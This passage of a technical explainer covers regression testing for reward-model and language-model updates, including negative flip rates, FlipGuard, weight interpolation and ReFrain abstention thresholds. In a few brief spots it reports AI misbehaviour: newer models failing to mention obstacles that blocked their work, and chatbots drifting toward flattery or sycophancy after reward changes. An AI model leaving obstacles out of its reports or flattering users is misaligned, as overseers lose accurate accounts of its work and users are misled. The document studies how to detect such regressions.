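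Some developers avoid the problem instead. *φ-DPO* (2026), a method for teaching vision-language models a series of tasks, uses a form of DPO because its developers considered it infeasible to update a reward model at every step. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes an update that requires less compute: it freezes the underlying language model and retrains only the reward head while the chatbot trains. Changing only the head can still alter the scores of old answers, as with BiasReducer.

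## Testing an update by counting what it breaks

None of the update methods so far is guaranteed to preserve old behavior in cases nobody has listed, so developers have to run the old and new versions on the same cases and count the ones that got worse. Suppose a reward model ranks 700 of 1,000 stored preference pairs correctly, and an update fixes 80 of the other 300 but breaks 60 of the 700.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
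|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 640 | 60 |
| Old version wrong | 80 | 220 |

Accuracy rises from 70% to 72%, but 6% of all pairs go from right to wrong. These are 8.6% of the pairs that were right before the update.

The count of 60 broken pairs is also more certain than the gain in accuracy. Only the 140 pairs that changed are evidence of whether accuracy improved. If fixes and breaks were equally likely, the difference between them would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{140} \approx 12$, so a lead of 20 could easily be luck (p ≈ 0.09).

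### From image classifiers to language models

Yan and colleagues, who introduced the negative flip rate, found that even a large gain in accuracy doesn't eliminate negative flips. ResNet-152 is far more accurate than AlexNet, an early image classifier, but it still misclassified some images that AlexNet had classified correctly, about 3% of the test set.

One of their experiments is similar to adding concepts. They trained a classifier on 500 kinds of object, then trained a new one on those and 500 more. On images of the original 500 kinds, accuracy fell from 80.7% to 76.4%. The flip rate was 8.05%, so the new classifier must also have corrected the old one's mistakes on about 3.7% of the images. Some loss is unsurprising, because a classifier with twice as many labels has more wrong labels to choose from.

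Focal distillation trains the new model to imitate the old one's outputs, with six times as much weight on images the old model got right. When the new model was the same design retrained from new random weights, this cut the flip rate from 6.4% to 2.4% and hardly changed accuracy. When the update added the 500 new kinds of object, it cut the rate only from 8.05% to 7.07%. A method that works well against random differences between training runs may therefore do little against the effects of a new concept.

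*Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2021) reports the same problem in language tasks. Fine-tuning BERT a second time on the same task, with only the random seed changed, broke between 2.3% and 4.2% of cases on four tasks. Moving to a larger BERT raised accuracy at spotting duplicate questions by 0.35 percentage points but broke 2.8% of cases, eight times the net gain.

They wrote the goal as a constrained problem, with a limit $C$ on the flip rate:

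$$\min_\theta\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{NFR}(\theta) \le C.$$

Training can't enforce this constraint directly, because the number of flips changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. Xie and colleagues instead penalized KL divergence from the old model's predictions, but only on examples that the old model had got right and the new model was currently getting wrong. After a change of seed, the penalty lowered the average flip rate over seven tasks from 4.3% to 3.0%. A majority vote of five new models lowered it to 1.9% without using the old model, probably because voting averages out random differences between runs. For the move to the larger BERT, the penalty worked better than voting.

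### Mixing the old weights back in

A developer can also reduce flips after training has finished. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, continued training an old text classifier on old and new data together, then mixed the two sets of weights:

$$\theta_{\text{mixed}} = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{old}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{new}}.$$

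Changing $\alpha$ takes no further training, so a developer can adjust it when users complain. The table shows the results of adding categories, with the negative flip rate first and accuracy second, both in percent.

| Update | Retrained without the old weights | Continued from the old weights | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice commands, 47 to 60 categories | 3.2 / 83.9 | 2.4 / 83.8 | 1.4 / 83.2 |
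| Banking questions, 70 to 77 categories | 2.8 / 86.5 | 1.8 / 86.3 | 1.0 / 86.0 |
| News articles, 3 to 4 categories | 3.5 / 87.9 | 4.2 / 87.9 | 3.6 / 87.6 |

In the news experiment, which added one category, mixing did no better than ordinary retraining. Mixing can also undo the update, because the old model never learned the new categories. Once the old weights dominate, accuracy on those categories quickly falls to zero.

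These flip rates also look lower than they should because a quarter of the news test articles belong to the new category. The old model could not have classified those articles correctly, so they can't be negative flips. The mixed model's flip rate is 3.6% across all the test articles, but 4.8% among those in the three old categories.

Companies also replace a product's entire language model. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, fine-tuned Llama 1 and Llama 2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a short text. Accuracy rose from 72.74% with Llama 1 to 72.91% with Llama 2, but 10.27% of the questions went from right to wrong.

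The method trains a small set of low-rank weights on top of the new model. The model in training learns to imitate the new model where it predicts the next word correctly and the old model where it doesn't. Flips fell to 6.10% and accuracy rose to 79.53%. The higher accuracy alone would account for more than half of the drop in flips, since a model that makes fewer errors has fewer chances to flip. If flips had fallen only in proportion to errors, the rate would have been about 7.8%.

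Imitating the old model is less useful when that model performs poorly. Phi 1, a small language model, solved 3.4% of a set of school mathematics problems, and its successor, Phi 1.5, solved 30.0%. With imitation, the number of flips hardly changed, and Phi 1.5's success rate fell to 27.0%.

### Flips without a correct answer

A chatbot's answer is rarely just right or wrong, so a flip needs another definition. For summaries, Echterhoff and colleagues counted any drop in word overlap with a reference summary as a flip. By that standard, 49% of summaries got worse between Llama 1 and Llama 2, although the average score rose slightly. Rewording alone could produce a figure near one half, because even a tiny drop counts, so they also measured the average size of the drops.

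Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *FlipGuard*, define flips for a chatbot during preference training. They start with a model $\pi_0$ that has learned from example answers and train it further into $\pi$. With PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, both models answer the same prompt and a reward model $R$ scores the answers. A flip occurs if the old answer wins by more than a small tolerance $\epsilon$:

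$$R(x, y_{\text{old}}) - R(x, y_{\text{new}}) > \epsilon.$$

With DPO, they look at the preferred answer $y^+$ in each stored pair. A flip occurs if training has made that answer less likely:

$$\log \pi_0(y^+ \mid x) - \log \pi(y^+ \mid x) > \epsilon.$$

They recommend a tolerance of 0.1 for PPO and 0 for DPO.

The DPO version counts a flip whenever the preferred answer becomes less likely, even if the rejected answer drops even more in likelihood, so it can detect damage that the margin between the two doesn't show. It could also raise a false alarm, since the chatbot might now be giving an even better answer that isn't in the data.

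### FlipGuard's conditional penalty

FlipGuard adds a term to the usual training loss that applies only to flipped cases:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} - \gamma\, \mathbf{1}[\text{flip}]\, \log \pi(y \mid x).$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\text{flip}]$ is 1 for a flip and 0 otherwise. The answer $y$ is the old model's answer in PPO and the preferred answer in DPO. Minimizing the term makes that answer more likely. The DPO penalty stops once the answer is as likely as it was before training, so the model can still improve elsewhere. The weight $\gamma$ is small, 0.01 in most experiments, so that the penalty doesn't outweigh the new objective.

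Zhu and colleagues derive the term from the KL divergence between the old and new models. But in the DPO version, it amounts to ordinary supervised training on the preferred answer, and the old model only determines when that training applies.

They trained Mistral 7B on three English datasets and ChatGLM3-6B, another open model, on CValues, a Chinese dataset about safety and responsibility. Judges then compared each trained model's answers with those of its starting model. A loss to the starting model counted as a negative flip. To test whether the condition matters, they also trained versions with the penalty applied to every case. The table shows GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts in percent.

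| Dataset and method | Flips, no penalty | Flips, penalty on every case | Flips, FlipGuard | Wins, no penalty | Wins, FlipGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, PPO | 26.5 | 29.3 | 24.1 | 32.2 | 36.4 |
| UltraFeedback, DPO | 39.9 | 32.2 | 31.9 | 35.4 | 45.9 |
| HH-RLHF, PPO | 24.1 | 21.0 | 20.5 | 56.0 | 55.8 |
| HH-RLHF, DPO | 32.2 | 36.0 | 28.3 | 50.0 | 44.1 |
| Summarization, PPO | 38.2 | 32.2 | 23.0 | 18.6 | 26.0 |
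| Summarization, DPO | 48.2 | 34.1 | 23.1 | 27.2 | 56.8 |
| CValues, PPO | 20.1 | 21.2 | 16.1 | 59.7 | 64.9 |
| CValues, DPO | 53.6 | 41.9 | 28.0 | 28.7 | 51.4 |

FlipGuard had the fewest flips in every row. On UltraFeedback with DPO, however, its condition for applying the penalty barely affected flips, which were 32.2% when every case was penalized and 31.9% with FlipGuard. The condition had a larger effect on wins, raising them from 41.5% to 45.9%.

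FlipGuard helped most where ordinary training had gone badly. On three of the four datasets, the model trained with plain DPO lost to its starting model more often than it won. On UltraFeedback, plain DPO cut the model's score on school mathematics from 39.9% to 5.5%, and adding FlipGuard raised it only to 24.7%. For three other 7-billion-parameter models trained on UltraFeedback, FlipGuard lowered DPO's flip rate by just 1.7 to 1.9 points, with Llama 3 70B as the judge.

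The PPO version has a more serious weakness for reward-model updates, because it uses the reward model to find flips and so can't detect errors in that model. If an update makes the reward model overrate flattery, a chatbot that switches from a candid answer to a flattering one appears to have improved, so FlipGuard doesn't intervene.

### Adding refusals within a loss budget

FlipGuard discourages flips but sets no limit on them. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (Zhang, 2026) sets a limit for a narrower kind of update, which teaches a trained model to abstain from questions it can't answer. The model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, answers multiple-choice questions about images. For some questions, Zhang removed the correct option, replaced the options with irrelevant ones or swapped the image, so that no option is correct and the model should choose "none of the above".

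Zhang's method, ReFrain, leaves the model's weights frozen. A small linear classifier reads the scores that the model gives every possible first word of its answer, and turns them into a single score $s(x)$ for how answerable the question seems. If $f(x)$ is the model's original answer and $\tau$ a threshold, the final output is

$$g(x) = \begin{cases} \text{“none of the above”} & \text{if } s(x) < \tau, \\ f(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

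This veto can only block an answer, never change one ordinary answer into another, so a correct answer is lost only if the veto blocks it. Raising the threshold blocks more bad guesses but also more correct answers.

To set the threshold, Zhang takes answerable questions held out from training and picks the highest value that keeps the number of correct answers lost within a set limit. Suppose the model correctly answered five such questions, with scores of −6, −2, 1, 3 and 4. With a limit of zero, the threshold can be no higher than −6. With a limit of one, it can rise to −2, and the veto then also applies to an unanswerable question that scores −4.

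The real calibration set had 2,406 answerable questions, so a budget of 0.5% allowed 12 losses. Zhang then tested on 5,626 other answerable questions and 5,052 unanswerable ones. The last column of the table covers 57 answers the model had learned to get right in the previous training stage.

| Method | Correct abstention | Correct answers lost | Errors fixed | Recent gains kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
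| No abstention stage | 54.6% | 0 | 0 | 57 |
| ReFrain, budget 0 | 61.9% | 0 | 0 | 57 |
| ReFrain, budget 0.5% | 74.1% | 8 | 0 | 55 |
| Same classifier, default threshold | 92.2% | 298 | 0 | 45 |
| CLIP-UP EmbLoRA | 64.7% | 62 | 41 | 40 |
| Plain abstention training | 87.5% | 140 | 33 | 23 |

The two rows with 8 and 298 losses use the same classifier and differ only in the threshold. CLIP-UP EmbLoRA instead trains the model further, with an added signal for how well the text matches the image. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell by only 0.37 points, the net result of 62 losses and 41 repairs.

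Recently learned answers were the most likely to be lost. CLIP-UP EmbLoRA lost 30% of the 57 recent gains but about 1% of the other correct answers. Plain abstention training lost 60% of the recent gains and about 2% of the others. The 57 answers come from 28 groups of related images, so the 30% and 60% figures are rough, but they are a good reason to include whatever the last update fixed in the preservation set.

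A budget met on one set of questions may be exceeded on another. With a budget of 1%, ReFrain lost 1.24% of the answerable test questions. Zhang also froze the models and thresholds and tested them once on new science diagrams. At the 0.5% setting, ReFrain lost none of 836 correct answers and raised correct abstention from 21.7% to 66.1%. Plain abstention training reached 71.0%, lost 4 correct answers and fixed 5 wrong ones. The stricter method therefore had little advantage on those images.

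ReFrain requires the new behavior to be a single fixed output, which is not true of most new concepts. But some reward systems do contain a threshold that could be calibrated the same way. Llama 2's developers, for example, could have set their safety cutoff, which was 0.15, by choosing the highest value that moved at most a fixed share of accepted answers from the helpfulness score to the safety score. The zero-loss check on robot patches corresponds to setting the allowed share to zero.

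### Comparing two reward models pair by pair

A developer can combine these ideas into a single test procedure. Before updating the reward model, the developer freezes the preservation set and decides which rankings should change. The developer can use one part of the set to choose between candidate versions, but should hold back another part until the final check, as with Zhang's science diagrams, because a version chosen for having few flips on a set will look better on that set than it is.

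Both versions then score every pair. Since raw scores don't compare, the developer first rescales each version's margins, for example by dividing them by their standard deviation. The useful output is a list of pairs, as in this invented example:

| Pair | Old margin | New margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light switch: careful answer over brisk one | −1.0 | 0.9 | Intended change |
| Picture hanging: short steps over history | 1.5 | 0.1 | Ranking kept, margin almost gone |
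| Painting a wall: full steps over a single line | 0.8 | −0.2 | Negative flip |

A flip count would include only the last pair, so the developer also needs a limit on how far a margin may shrink. If training uses several reward signals, the developer should compare scores from the full weighted sum.

### A separate result for each concept

The overall flip rate can hide damage to one concept. In the example of 1,000 pairs, 60 flipped, or 6%. If 30 of those flips were among 50 pairs about electrical safety, the update broke the reward model's judgments on 60% of the pairs about that subject.

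OpenAI's November 2026 release shows why it helps to look at each test's results separately. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, though, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Averaging all the tests could have hidden this. The announcement doesn't link the change to a reward, and the models differ in many other ways. OpenAI released the new models with added instructions in Codex that substantially reduce the omissions.

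In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) built MRMBench, a set of tests for reward models that covers harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For each quality, they freeze the reward model and train a small classifier to predict a label, such as "harmful" or "harmless", from the model's internal representation of an answer. High accuracy means that the representation contains information about that quality.

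None of the reward models tested ranked high on all six qualities. Two small models based on Gemma had similar averages on the easier version of the benchmark, 74.4% and 74.6%, but scored 54.5% and 74.0% on harmlessness. Some tests may not be sensitive enough to reveal a change, since five reward models scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, perhaps by always choosing the more common label.

Huo and colleagues also trained ten reward models and used each to train a chatbot. For every quality, a reward model's accuracy on the benchmark's harder version correlated above 0.8 with how often its chatbot's answers beat those of the starting model. The reward models' training sets ranged from 50,000 to 400,000 preference pairs, and more data probably improved both accuracy and win rate, so the correlation is weaker evidence that the benchmark can distinguish old and new versions of the same model.

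MRMBench also measures what a reward model represents, not which responses it scores higher. An edit to the reward head alone, like BiasReducer's, could therefore reverse thousands of rankings without changing the benchmark result. Developers who use MRMBench still need labeled preference pairs for each concept.

### Testing the policy that learns from the new reward

The next step is to train a policy on the updated reward and compare its answers with the old policy's. Answer C in the picture example would appear only at this point. The test prompts should include some where the new reward never applied, because ChatGPT's mentions of goblins spread into conversations of that kind.

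The judge of the answers has to be separate from the reward model. If the new reward model picks the winners, the test can miss that model's own errors, as FlipGuard with PPO can. Human reviewers or a separate language model can compare the two answers without knowing which policy wrote which.

### Separating flips from noise

Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so a chatbot can seem to regress even when its behavior hasn't changed. If it passes each test prompt 90% of the time and a developer tries each prompt once before and once after the update, $0.9 \times 0.1 = 9\%$ of prompts will go from pass to fail. If the developer instead takes five answers per prompt each time and counts the majority result, that share falls below 1%. A reward model that outputs a fixed number for each answer doesn't have this problem.

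Training is noisy for reward models as well as policies. To measure this noise, a developer can retrain on the old data with several random seeds, then do the same with the new concept added. If the runs without the concept break 46 pairs on average and the runs with it break 60, the concept accounts for about 14 of the 60, and retraining alone would have broken the rest.

That subtraction helps the developer judge whether the new concept caused the breaks, but it doesn't make the release any safer. Users of the new version will encounter all 60 broken cases, whatever the cause. The developer could look for a seed with fewer flips, as long as the final check uses cases that weren't used to choose the seed.

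### What zero flips can show

If the true flip rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no flips in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%. For 300 cases,

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 1.0\%.$$

If none of 300 test cases flips, the true flip rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. After $n$ cases without a flip, this upper limit is approximately $3/n$, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without a flip. The same calculation applies to each concept separately. If the 300 cases cover six concepts with 50 cases each, the flip rate within any one concept could be as high as 5.8%.

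The cases also have to be independent. Zhang's 836 preserved answers come from only 228 groups of related questions, in which the same question recurs with its options in a different order. Counting each group once gives an upper limit of about 1.3% on the loss rate. Counting every answer separately would give a limit below 0.4%, which is too low.

Even then, the limit applies only to the kinds of case that the developer sampled. A test made of three hundred factual questions does not measure flattery. OpenAI's launch tests for the April 2025 update did not measure sycophancy, so even perfect scores on them could not have ruled it out.
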